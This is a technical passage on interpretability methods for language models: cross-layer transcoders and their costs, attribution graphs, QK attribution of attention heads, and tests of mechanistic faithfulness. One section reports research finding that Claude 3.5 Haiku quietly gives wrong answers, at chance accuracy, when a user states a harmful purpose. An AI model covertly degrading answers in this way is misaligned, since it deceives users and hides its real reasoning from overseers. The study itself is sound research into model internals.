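All these tools need a set of transcoders for the model under study. The table combines the lists on PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page and in Decode Research's *Releases* up to April 2026 with those from two groups that trained their own transcoders. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models. The company BluelightAI trained CLTs for Qwen3.

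| Model | Parameters | Per-layer transcoders | CLTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | Yes | 270M and 1B only |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 8B | Yes | None listed |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | Yes | From BluelightAI |
| GPT-OSS | 20B | None listed | Yes |

The largest of these models has 27 billion parameters, so people outside the big laboratories still can't trace anything close to a frontier model. For the larger Gemma 3 models, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* suggests using the transcoders with about 16,000 features per layer instead of 262,000, because circuit analysis becomes so computationally intensive. Training transcoders also takes a lot of hardware, and *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) used 32 Nvidia H200 GPUs to train the Llama 8B set.

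Published applications of CLTs were still scarce in 2026. Draye and colleagues cite two by outside groups: *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), which studies how models handle several languages, and a replication by the interpretability company Goodfire.

### Repeating the Dallas experiment

Hanna and colleagues repeated the Dallas experiment on Gemma 2 2B, using a CLT with 2.5 million features. The graph again contained Texas features between "Dallas" and "Austin". They set these features to −4 times their original activation and added California features from a prompt about Oakland at ten times their original strength. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44 to 9 per cent, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30 per cent. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, adding the California features at only twice their strength had raised "Sacramento" to 97 per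 cent. The small model seems to use the same intermediate step, but a stronger intervention had a weaker effect on its answer.

They also traced how the model continues a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan's sport. The graph had separate features for basketball and for Spanish, and suppressing the Spanish features made the model continue in English. Both results show that the method works on a model Anthropic didn't train, but they aren't fully independent confirmation, since Lindsey and Ameisen were among the authors and the team knew from the Haiku study what to look for.

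### The greater-than mechanism

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* (2025) is a more independent test. It examines how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11, a behaviour that Dunefsky and colleagues had studied with per-layer transcoders. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had traced this behaviour to individual MLP neurons in 2023. Those neurons promote years after whichever starting year the prompt gives and suppress earlier ones.

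Goodfire trained a CLT with 49,152 features in each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, on 100 million tokens. On average, 79 features were active per token. They built one graph, for the 1711 prompt, and took the 16 features with the strongest edges to each of the ten most likely outputs. They then ran about 100 versions of the prompt with different starting years. For each version, they added up everything a feature writes to later layers and took the dot product of that sum with the output vector of every possible year. This gave a grid of starting years against predicted years for each feature.

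The CLT does have features for large numbers. The feature with the strongest edge to "18" is in layer 8 and is most active before later dates in texts full of dates, including one in Roman numerals. On the grid, it promotes years above 12, especially those above 60. But unlike the 2023 neurons, it does so almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790.

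Other features depend very heavily on the starting year. One contributes only when the war begins in years 6 to 14, and it promotes end years from 10 to about 30. Another contributes only when the war begins in year 11. A feature that ranked 14th of 137 by influence promotes small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

Some features follow numerical patterns that the 2023 study hadn't reported. One promotes multiples of 5, and another promotes even numbers after odd starting years. In ordinary text, the even-number feature is most active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as "pros and cons", and Goodfire suggests that it represents opposition in general. That suggestion rests on the examples that activate the feature most strongly, and the researchers picked the clearest features by hand.

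The CLT therefore recovered the behaviour but divided it up differently. The neurons appear to make a comparison, whereas several CLT features look like entries in a table of special cases. Both accounts could be right, because many narrow features can add up to a dividing line that moves. Goodfire warns that its grids show each feature in isolation, and that choosing features from one prompt may have let in some irrelevant ones. The comparison also did not include steering, which might have shown which features the model depends on.

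Lindsey, Nanda and colleagues describe a similar mismatch for addition. Other research suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs instead show lookup-table features, like the 6-and-9 feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Transcoders are trained to reproduce the MLP's output with few features, and nothing in that training preserves the geometry of the original representation. The researchers call the result "shattered" geometry. They also point out that each graph traces one calculation, such as 57 + 39, so finding the general algorithm requires comparing many graphs.

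### Why CLTs grow so large

For a model with L layers, per-layer transcoders need L blocks of decoder weights. A CLT needs L(L + 1)/2, one for each pair of a source layer and a layer it writes to. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and a residual stream with 2,304 dimensions. With 16,384 features per layer, the numbers are:

- decoder blocks: 26 × 27 / 2 = 351
- weights per block: 16,384 × 2,304 ≈ 37.7 million
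- CLT decoders: 351 × 37.7 million ≈ 13.2 billion weights
- per-layer decoders: 26 × 37.7 million ≈ 1 billion weights

The encoders add another billion weights in both cases. The CLT has about 14 billion weights in total, which makes it more than five times the size of the model it is meant to explain.

Training takes far more memory than storing the weights. Adam, the usual training algorithm, keeps two running averages for every weight. Lindsey, Nanda and colleagues found that the weights can be 16-bit numbers, but training generally became unstable unless the averages were 32-bit. Each weight therefore takes 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 bytes. The total is about 140 gigabytes for this CLT and 20 gigabytes for the per-layer transcoders. An H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 gigabytes of memory.

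The gap in size between CLTs and per-layer transcoders widens with depth. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and a stream of 5,376 dimensions, so a CLT with the same 16,384 features per layer would have 1,953 decoder blocks and about 172 billion decoder weights, compared with 5.5 billion for per-layer transcoders. That CLT would still be coarse, with about three features per stream dimension, compared with seven in the Gemma 2 example.

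Moving from per-layer transcoders to a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) increases computing time less than memory. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) estimates that training per-layer transcoders with 8,000 features per layer for a 28-layer, 7-billion-parameter model takes about 9.5 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. More than half of these run the model to get its activations, which a CLT needs too. By the same formula, a CLT with as many features would take about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than four times as many, although it has nearly eight times as many weights.

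The training data also takes up space, because it includes the input and output of every MLP for each token. In Llama 3.2 1B, that is 16 layers × 2 vectors × 2,048 numbers × 2 bytes, or about 131 kilobytes per token, so a billion tokens take up about 131 terabytes.

### Ways to cut the cost

The simplest remedy is to use per-layer transcoders and accept longer paths. Lindsey, Nanda and colleagues compared them with CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. CLTs had better replacement scores, even when both designs had the same number of weights, but the difference wasn't dramatic. Experiments on toy models also suggest that a CLT's shortcuts can misrepresent the steps a model takes. Per-layer transcoders therefore look like a reasonable compromise for many purposes.

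Skip transcoders try to get some of the benefit of a CLT at little extra cost. They add a linear map from the MLP's input x to its output:

ŷ = W_dec f + b + W_skip x

The extra matrix handles the linear part of the MLP's computation, so the features f can model the rest. For Gemma 2 2B, it would add only about 5 million weights per layer. But it has no labelled features, and it passes on any errors already in x.

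The evidence on skip transcoders conflicts. Lindsey, Nanda and colleagues found that they reduced reconstruction error without clearly improving the replacement score. McDougall and colleagues found that skip connections helped both per-layer transcoders and CLTs. In their graph comparison, which used one acronym prompt on Gemma 3 1B, skip connections let fewer features account for a given share of the influence. The two groups used different models and measures, so both results may hold. A circuit-tracer bug that made the error nodes of skip transcoders too large may also distort comparisons of published graphs. Decode Research fixed the bug in January 2026.

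Another option is to keep the cross-layer connections but have features share decoder weights. In one such design, which Lindsey, Nanda and colleagues call an incremental CLT, all features that write to a layer use the same set of decoders there. It came close to a full CLT when combined with a skip connection, but otherwise did no better than per-layer transcoders of the same size. The researchers hadn't yet worked out why.

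The features in a CLT could also write to fewer layers. If each feature in the 26-layer example wrote only to its own layer and the next four, the CLT would need 120 decoder blocks instead of 351. But this limit would reduce the benefit for the features that gain most from a CLT. The Copenhagen features described earlier, for example, write from layer 1 directly to much later layers, and would again need a chain of copies. Lindsey, Nanda and colleagues list this as an open question.

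Other remedies reduce the computing resources needed to train a CLT without changing its design. Few features are active on any token, so software can skip the decoder rows of the inactive ones. McDougall and colleagues report that this makes the computation grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square. It does not reduce memory use, so they also divided the decoder weights among many devices. Dividing the features among GPUs this way does not in itself reduce accuracy, but the GPUs have to exchange results at every step. Once a CLT is too large for a single machine, usually one with eight GPUs, slow connections between machines can delay training.

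McDougall and colleagues also started their CLTs from trained single-layer models. Simply joining these models would have produced many copies of the same feature, so they went through the layers in order and, each time they chose a feature, ruled out the most similar ones in later layers. This shortens training, but the CLT starts with features selected for a different architecture.

A researcher can recompute the activations during training or store them in compressed form. EleutherAI's clt-training recomputes them, which saves disk space but prevents shuffling the tokens. Lindsey, Nanda and colleagues found that skipping the shuffle made training less stable but barely affected the final result. Draye and colleagues store each number in 8 bits and compress the files further. This reduces storage by a factor of up to 3.6 but introduces a 12.5 per cent error into the activations the CLT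 is trained on.

With these techniques, Draye and colleagues trained a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 features per layer, or about 18 billion decoder weights. Training took 17 hours on one machine with eight H100s. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for their CLTs, similar to those of earlier CLTs. An academic group can now train a CLT for a model of this size. But the run used 300 million tokens, compared with about 16 billion for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a 27-billion-parameter model would need a CLT roughly ten times as large.

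### Reading the graphs

A trained person needs an hour or two to understand one graph, and better hardware doesn't shorten that time. Hanna and colleagues call labelling and grouping "highly manual". Long prompts make this work harder. If 100 features are active per token, a 64-token prompt has 6,400 feature nodes and about 20 million possible pairs, while a 1,000-token prompt has 100,000 nodes and about 5 billion pairs. When Neuronpedia added graphs for Qwen3-4B, a model that writes out its reasoning, Lin noted that prompts were limited to 64 tokens.

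Automatic labelling is the more developed half of the problem. Neuronpedia and CLT-Forge both collect the texts that most strongly activate a feature and have a language model write a description. The descriptions can be poor. One feature in a Dallas graph was automatically labelled "AssemblyCulture", although its strongest example was a Texas government document that mentions Austin.

Probe prompting, a method from late 2025, labels and groups features by testing them on new prompts. A language model lists the concepts in the original prompt, such as Dallas, Texas and capital, and the researcher checks the list. Each concept then gets a short probe, such as "A city in Texas, USA is Dallas". Software records where each feature is most active across all the probes. A feature that keeps peaking on "Texas" gets the label "Texas", and one that peaks on "is" just before "Austin" gets the label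 "say Austin". Features with the same label form a supernode.

On five prompts for Gemma 2 2B, the graphs made from these supernodes had an average replacement score of 0.54 and a completeness of 0.83, compared with 0.70 and 0.90 for the larger graphs they came from. These scores show that the method kept most of the important features, but they hardly depend on how it grouped them. Features in the same supernode peaked on the same token more consistently than features grouped by two clustering methods used for comparison, but this was nearly guaranteed because the method sorts features by where they peak. Nobody had yet steered the supernodes to check that their members have the same function in the model.

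The labels also carried over only partly to similar prompts. When the prompt named a different city, about 64 per cent of the features behaved as before: more than 80 per cent in early layers, but at most half in late ones. On a French prompt, English probes produced no usable groups until someone added French probes and adjusted the word lists by hand.

Researchers have also tried comparing the shapes of graphs. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes circuit-motifs, a tool by Michael Kenney that looks for small recurring patterns of connections, as biologists do in gene networks. Such patterns could help sort large numbers of graphs, but a person would still have to work out what the features represent.

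## Tracing why attention moves information

Attribution graphs freeze attention, so they leave out why a head read from a particular token, which on some prompts is the most important step.

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge to the output from "Sally" features on the earlier "Sally", which means the model copied the name. The graph doesn't show why the model copied that word rather than another.

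In a second example, a user asks when World War II ended and offers the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers "B", and the graph has a direct edge from "B" features on the option's letter to the output. A model that always chose the second option could produce the same edge.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to show which heads carried each edge and which features made those heads attend where they did.

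### Splitting a score into pairs of features

A head computes a score for every token it can read from. The token it is updating supplies a query vector, the other token supplies a key vector, and the score is their scaled dot product:

score(t, s) = x_t · W_QK x_s / √d

Here x_t and x_s are the residual streams at the two tokens, W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices, and d is the length of the query vector. If an SAE rewrites each stream as a sum of features, the score becomes

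score(t, s) = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ(t) · aⱼ(s) · (vᵢ · W_QK vⱼ) / √d + remaining terms

where aᵢ(t) is the activation of feature i at token t and vᵢ is its direction. The remaining terms involve the SAE's constant vector or its error. Kamath and colleagues call this breakdown QK attribution. As *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out, the factor that contains W_QK depends only on the weights, and the activations determine how much it matters on a particular input.

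Suppose that two features are active at the second "Aunt", one for the title with an activation of 2 and one for "a name comes next" with an activation of 1. On "Sally", a feature for the names of aunts and uncles has an activation of 3, and a feature for first names has an activation of 2. With invented weights, the four pairs contribute:

| | Aunt's or uncle's name (3) | First name (2) |
|---|---|---|
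| The title "Aunt" (2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
| A name comes next (1) | 1 × 3 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 |

The total score is 4.6, and most of it comes from one pair. Suppose the text also mentions a friend called Tom, whose name activates only the first-name feature, again at 2. Tom's score is 0.4 + 1.2 = 1.6. The head converts scores into attention weights with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. If these were the only two names, "Sally" would get 95 per cent of the attention. Without the feature for aunts and uncles, both names would score 1.6 and each would get half.

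QK attribution explains a token's score, but its attention weight also depends on the other tokens' scores. If "Tom" had also scored 4.6, "Sally" would have received half the attention with the same four contributions. Kamath and colleagues can compute the breakdown for every token, but they have no automatic way to find the tokens whose low scores mattered.

The number of feature pairs also grows quickly. A transcoder feature's pre-activation has one term for each source, so 100 active sources give 100 terms. For a single head and a single pair of tokens, an attention score has one term for each pair of features, so 100 active features at each token give 10,000 terms. Doubling the number of features at each token quadruples the number of terms. Researchers therefore look at the largest terms first, or add up all the terms that contain a given feature.

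### Finding the heads behind an edge

An edge in a transcoder graph combines every route through the attention heads. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a vector that crosses five layers has 13 options at each one, because it can also bypass the heads. That makes about 371,000 routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. An edge can then pass through several heads in the same layer, but not through a chain of heads. Head h contributes

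loading(h) = a_s · a_t · (v_t · W_h v_s) · A_h(t, s)

where s and t are the source and target features, W_h is the matrix that determines what the head copies, and A_h(t, s) is its attention weight between the two tokens.

The edges pass through the original MLPs again, so they are no longer linear. Kamath and colleagues accepted this drawback because the alternatives they tried, which also used sparse features for the attention layers, accumulated larger errors from layer to layer, and error nodes then dominated the graphs.

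### Names, options and bananas

On the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads that copy the name respond to two properties of "Sally", that it is a name and that it is the name of an aunt or uncle. To test this, the researchers suppressed the features for the second property on "Sally", but only where they entered the QK circuits of the most important heads. The model then predicted generic names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

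The researchers had to change between 3 and 10 per cent of the model's heads to get this effect. They suspect that later heads compensate when one head stops attending to "Sally". When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many changes.

The graph also showed how "Sally" got the information that it names an aunt. Query features for first names match key features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr.", so a group of heads at "Sally" reads from the word before it and records that the word was "Aunt". This account leaves out position, so it doesn't explain how each name in a text with several titles would attend to the nearest one.

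On the World War II question, the important heads attend to tokens where a "correct answer" feature is active. They tend to do this somewhat in any context, but more strongly when other features indicate that the model has to answer a multiple-choice question. When the researchers suppressed the "correct answer" feature on option B and added it to A or C, the model's choice shifted accordingly, so the model doesn't simply prefer the second option.

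The most surprising case was a question about whether a banana is yellow. The model answers "Yes", or "No" if the question says red instead. The researchers found no clear evidence that it recalls the colour of bananas and compares that with the colour in the question, as one would expect. In both graphs, the features that led to the answer received strong input from fairly generic features on the word "banana", and those inputs did not explain why the answers differed.

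Different heads carried the edge in the two cases. The researchers call those that carried it when the colour was right concordance heads, and those that carried it when the colour was wrong discordance heads. "Yellow" and "banana" features together raise the score in the concordance heads and lower it in the discordance heads, while "red" and "banana" do the opposite. When the researchers replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of both groups, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads appear to help check whether 18 + 5 = 23. A graph that adds all the heads together would not show this mechanism.

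### Harmful intent and wrong answers

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for November 2025, Purvi Goel and three colleagues used QK attribution to study why Claude 3.5 Haiku gives wrong answers to some users. They wrote 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, all of which the model answered correctly. Accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent when each question followed a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer.

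Guessing would give about 50 per cent accuracy, so the model wasn't consistently choosing the wrong option. It might have lost the information about which answer was correct, or selected the correct answer and then switched to the other in a later layer. The researchers tested both explanations.

The "correct answer" feature was weaker after a harmful statement, but in 93 per cent of cases it was still more active on the correct option than on the wrong one, so the information was still available inside the model. But the heads that normally select the answer no longer attended reliably to the correct option. They had often copied the wrong answer, which ruled out a late switch as the main explanation.

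QK attribution identified a query-side feature that the researchers called "refuse and redirect" because, in ordinary text, it is active when the assistant notices a harmful request and offers an alternative. This feature lowers the attention score of tokens where "harm detection" features are active. In one of these heads, that interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The researchers had also expected the feature to interact with the "correct answer" feature, but that interaction was negligible. The usual attraction to the correct answer remained, but the effect of "refuse and redirect" on harm-related tokens could outweigh it.

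Suppressing "refuse and redirect" raised accuracy from 48.1 to 93 per cent, and suppressing it only in the queries of some heads in the middle layers gave the same result. The second test is more informative because a refusal feature could affect the answer in many ways, and this intervention changed only its effect on where those heads attend.

The other half of the mechanism is less clear. If "harm detection" features on the correct option push attention away, suppressing them there should restore the answer. The researchers suppressed the one they had identified, but this didn't consistently restore the answer. Adding it to the wrong option raised accuracy to 81 per cent, though they had to intervene in more layers. They suggest that harm detection may be spread over several features. SAE-style errors also interact with "refuse and redirect" in ways they haven't explained.

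The base model, which Anthropic had not yet trained to act as an assistant, answered all 129 questions correctly even after the harmful statements. So the later training produced the behaviour, but it may have adapted a mechanism that already existed. The researchers found similar interactions when a user lists medical symptoms or asks for a fake invoice. They describe the work as preliminary, and they tested the feature on the same questions they used to identify it.

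### The same heads on other text

Kamath and colleagues label heads by what they do on one prompt and don't expect the labels to hold everywhere. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined whether such labels hold more widely, using a tool that shows where a head attends across a large sample of text. They describe four heads in detail. Three are in the early or middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a narrower study could easily misjudge their behaviour.

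Earlier work had identified one of these as a head that helps measure the width of a line of text. It does attend from one line break to the previous one, but it also connects the parts of long words that the tokenizer has split, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the parts of years, such as "1" and "776". The feature pairs for years seemed to cover 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tried every year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. A breakdown that is correct for each example can therefore still suggest the wrong general rule.

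The head that selects multiple-choice answers has a broader role. None of the texts in which it was most active contained a multiple-choice question. It seems to find whatever earlier content the model is about to repeat, including labels in a sentiment task and speakers in a dialogue. Different features are active in each case, but the head's key matrix maps them to similar vectors. Luger and colleagues lean towards treating this as a single behaviour, though they can't yet describe it precisely enough to test on every example.

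Another head attends to places listed under the wrong country. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, though one was foreign. In 98 per cent of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. This happens because the head's weights give a country and its own cities opposing query and key vectors, even though their vectors in the residual stream are slightly similar.

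The results on ordinary text were much messier. In one passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a", where an earlier head had written Zambia features after reading the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, which fits the account. But other examples had no odd one out, and some didn't involve places at all.

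The fourth head completes patterns, as the induction heads described earlier do. It is unusual only in its QK circuit, which matches sounds instead of words. At "gleam", the head attends to the line break after "dream" because both words have an "ee" sound, and it then promotes another line break.

Four heads are too few to show how common any of this is. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that Neuronpedia had pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, so researchers can now look for more cases.

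### Replacing attention with sparse parts

If one head does several jobs, researchers would rather trace each job separately, as transcoders let them do for MLPs. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues first tried the most direct equivalent, training a new attention layer with many simple heads to imitate an original one. Some of the new heads were interpretable, but the results were messy and the layer was difficult to train.

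The researchers had more success with multi-token transcoders. Each feature reads from one token, moves to others through its own fixed mixture of the original heads' attention patterns, and writes along a single direction. When they limited each feature to one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. This suggests that the model spreads some attention features over several heads. But the design takes its attention patterns from the original model, so it can't explain them.

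Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, learns its own attention patterns. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) replace an attention layer with thousands of Lorsa heads, only a few of which are active at a time. Each head writes along one direction, and groups of heads share a QK circuit. Many of Lorsa's parameters end up unused. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) attributes this partly to random initialization, since a real attention layer's output occupies only part of the available space. Initializing the heads within that part left far fewer parameters unused and improved accuracy.

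The research group OpenMOSS combined Lorsa with transcoders to build what it calls complete replacement models, which replace both attention and MLP layers with sparse features. In April 2026, Lin and colleagues added graphs built with such a model for Qwen3-1.7B to Neuronpedia. Attention features appear as separate nodes, and selecting one lists the pairs of query and key features that contributed most to its attention.

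In November 2026, nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, described a different replacement for GPT-2. It uses separate transcoders for the queries and keys, for the values that heads copy, and for the MLPs. The query and key transcoders rebuild each head's vectors from features, and the score is

ŝ = q̂ · k̂ / 8

where q̂ and k̂ are the rebuilt vectors and 8 is the square root of their length, 64. Only about 10 to 20 features are active per token in each transcoder, so a score has between 100 and 400 pairs to examine instead of thousands. The pairs add up to the rebuilt score, however, and explain the original only as far as the two agree.

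Jermyn and colleagues were also working on a way to avoid the quadratic growth. In their "QK diagonalization", each query feature interacts with only one key feature, so 100 features give 100 terms. The difficulty is finding features that still reproduce the attention pattern under this restriction.

Researchers can also change the model instead of the tool. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2 trained further to make its attention sparse. Accounting for 90 per cent of an edge then took 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads on average. On a prompt about the opposite of "large", five heads were enough, compared with more than 40 in the ordinary model. Computing a graph took minutes instead of hours. However, the graph describes the retrained model, and the original may work differently.

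### What remains untraced

Most sparse replacements give each attention feature a single output direction. Luger and colleagues point out that this splits a general behaviour, such as copying any repeated word, among many features. A single unit with many dimensions might describe such a behaviour better, but researchers have little experience interpreting such units. The QK circuits in these methods also have many dimensions.

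Researchers also don't know how often a model spreads one attention feature over several heads. Jermyn and colleagues considered their evidence for this significant, but it came from comparing trained replacements. In 2026, Luger and colleagues still knew of no confirmed example in a real language model.

Another gap is how tokens compete for a head's attention. A head could follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" just by giving A a higher score than B, but a researcher who examines one pair of tokens at a time wouldn't see the rule. Researchers have also studied heads that read over long distances less, although these may matter most in long conversations.

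Even the World War II question is only partly explained. The new graph shows that the heads attend to the option with the "correct answer" feature, and that this feature receives input from features for 1945 and the end of the war. Error nodes hide the connections between the question and the option, so Kamath and colleagues couldn't trace how the model recognised 1945 as the right year.

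## Tests of whether a traced path is the model's own

An attribution graph describes a replacement model. With the error terms added, that model's output on the prompt exactly matches the original's, but the two models may reach it by different steps, as two sorting algorithms can return the same list. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which the replacement model also responds to changes as the original does. Researchers can use a faithful graph to predict the effect of an untried intervention.

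*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) traces the problem to the switch from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE describes what a layer's activations contain, so a poor choice of features makes the description awkward but not false. A transcoder describes how a layer computes its output, so it can produce the right output through a different computation from the model's. A per-layer transcoder replaces only one layer and has to match the true output there, which limits how different its computation can be. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably be the same algorithm. However, a transcoder can still misrepresent the computation within a single layer.

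### A transcoder that memorises

Olah's example is a network that computes the absolute value of each number in a list, using two neurons per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random lists found these same neurons. Olah then made one particular list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for 5 per cent of the training data. The transcoder now developed a feature that fires on p and writes p:

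p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

The features that would otherwise have handled the three 1s shifted and no longer fired on p. The original network treats p like any other list, but the transcoder handles it separately because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for three.

With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, the feature's activation on p is 3 − 2 = 1, and the output is correct. If the first input number rises to 1.1, the original network changes only the first number of its output. The transcoder's feature also rises to 1.1, and so do all three numbers it writes. A graph based on this transcoder would show the first input contributing to the second and third outputs, which it doesn't do in the original network.

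The transcoder and the layer it imitates differ in their Jacobians, the matrices that list how much each output changes with each input. When Olah penalised this difference during training, the memorising feature disappeared. The penalty may not work as well in real models, where Olah expects superposition to add many small entries to a layer's Jacobian that a transcoder shouldn't copy. Olah describes the whole note as very preliminary.

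### Making the same change in both models

Ameisen and colleagues tested faithfulness in real models. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and recorded how much the activations of later features changed. They compared these changes with each feature's influence on later features in the graph. The Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.72. Influence also predicted the effect of an ablation on the output better than a feature's activation or its direct edge to the output did.

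This is good evidence that the graphs identify the connections that matter. It is weaker evidence of what those connections do, because the test ignored signs, so a pair could count as a success even if the graph showed one feature exciting another when it really suppressed it. Some of the agreement is also automatic, as with the first step of a path in the steering tests described earlier.

A broader test compared the local replacement model with the original. The researchers made the same change to both models at one token and measured how the activations at each later layer differed from those in an undisturbed run. One layer after the change, the resulting differences in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4.

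The discrepancies compounded from layer to layer. The directions of the changes drifted apart gradually, but their sizes could become completely wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause, since the original model rescales its residual stream after a change and the local replacement model does not. Larger CLTs were slightly less faithful than smaller ones, even though they reconstruct activations more accurately. Per-layer transcoders matched direction about as well as CLTs, and their overall error was smaller after one layer but grew slightly faster.

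A long path therefore deserves less trust than a short one. Most of the published case studies still passed their steering tests, but those tests were less demanding. The researchers usually changed a whole supernode and checked only whether later features and outputs moved in the expected direction. They also typically tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect.

A test is easier to pass if the researcher chooses the layer after seeing the results. Suppose an irrelevant intervention has a 5 per cent chance of looking successful at any one layer. If a researcher tries ten layers and the results are independent, the chance of at least one apparent success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Neighbouring layers usually give similar results, so the real figure would be lower, but the largest of the ten effects would still overstate the typical one.

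A researcher could avoid this by fixing the layer in advance or by giving a control group the same choice of layers. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines a suitable control group as a random set of features from outside all the labelled supernodes, with the same number in each layer as the group under test. If steering the random set has as much effect, the labels don't explain the result. This control is less necessary for some results. A favourable choice of layer probably couldn't make a model name Constantinople as the capital when it would otherwise have said Austin.

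### Two steps drawn as one

A CLT can depart further from the original than a per-layer transcoder, because its features help produce the outputs of layers they don't read from. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper, demonstrates this on a network whose weights the researchers set by hand. The network has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1. It has to recognise when a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer compares the two pairs:

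e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. The four values therefore add up to 2 when both pairs differ, which makes i equal to 1. Otherwise they add up to at most 1, and i is 0.

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table, in which four features were each active for a different one of the four inputs whose answer is yes. A single threshold is enough to pick out one input. For example, ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) is 1 when a and c are 1 and b and d are −1, and 0 for the other 15 inputs. Such a feature can write e, g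 and i at once.

A graph of this CLT shows the answer coming directly from the inputs, with the two comparisons as by-products. Cutting the connection between the layers stops the original network from producing the answer, but the graph implies that the network would still produce it. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same data kept both steps. The second transcoder could also use the original inputs, but after training it used only e, f, g and h.

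The CLT's training rewards the shortcut. When the answer is yes, the original network uses three neurons, while the CLT needs only one feature. That feature has to write to more layers, but the penalty hardly counts this. As described earlier, it depends on the length of all the feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has length √4 = 2. With the other constants set to 1, the penalties are

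- one feature that writes to four layers: tanh(2) ≈ 0.96
- four features that write to one layer each: 4 × tanh(1) ≈ 3.05

Some CLTs have no such penalty and keep only a fixed number of the most active features, so a feature can write to extra layers without being penalized.

The researchers suggest penalising each layer's decoder separately, or letting features write only to the next few layers, but they had not yet systematically tested either change. They also say that a lookup table may be impractical for more complex computations. With ten pairs of inputs instead of two, the same design would need 21 neurons, while the CLT would need 1,024 features for the "yes" cases alone.

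### Signs of the shortcut in language models

The true circuits of real language models are unknown, so evidence that CLTs take shortcuts in them is indirect. The researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers at every layer. They also compared existing transcoders for Gemma 2 2B. Nearly all of the CLT features' contribution to the model's top prediction came from the first two layers, while the contribution from per-layer transcoder features built up steadily across layers.

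This result would be expected if CLTs take shortcuts, but also if they work as intended, because a feature that persists through ten layers should appear once, at the first of them. The two sets of Gemma transcoders also came from different groups, so differences in training could explain some of the gap.

A case study gives more specific evidence. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT licence, a standard open-source software licence, and correctly continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". In the per-layer graph, some features promote forms of "sell", and others respond to lists of present-tense verbs and promote another such verb. The researchers found no counterpart to these verb-list features in the CLT graph. There, the features that promote "sell" received their input mainly from features in the first two layers, most of which respond to particular words.

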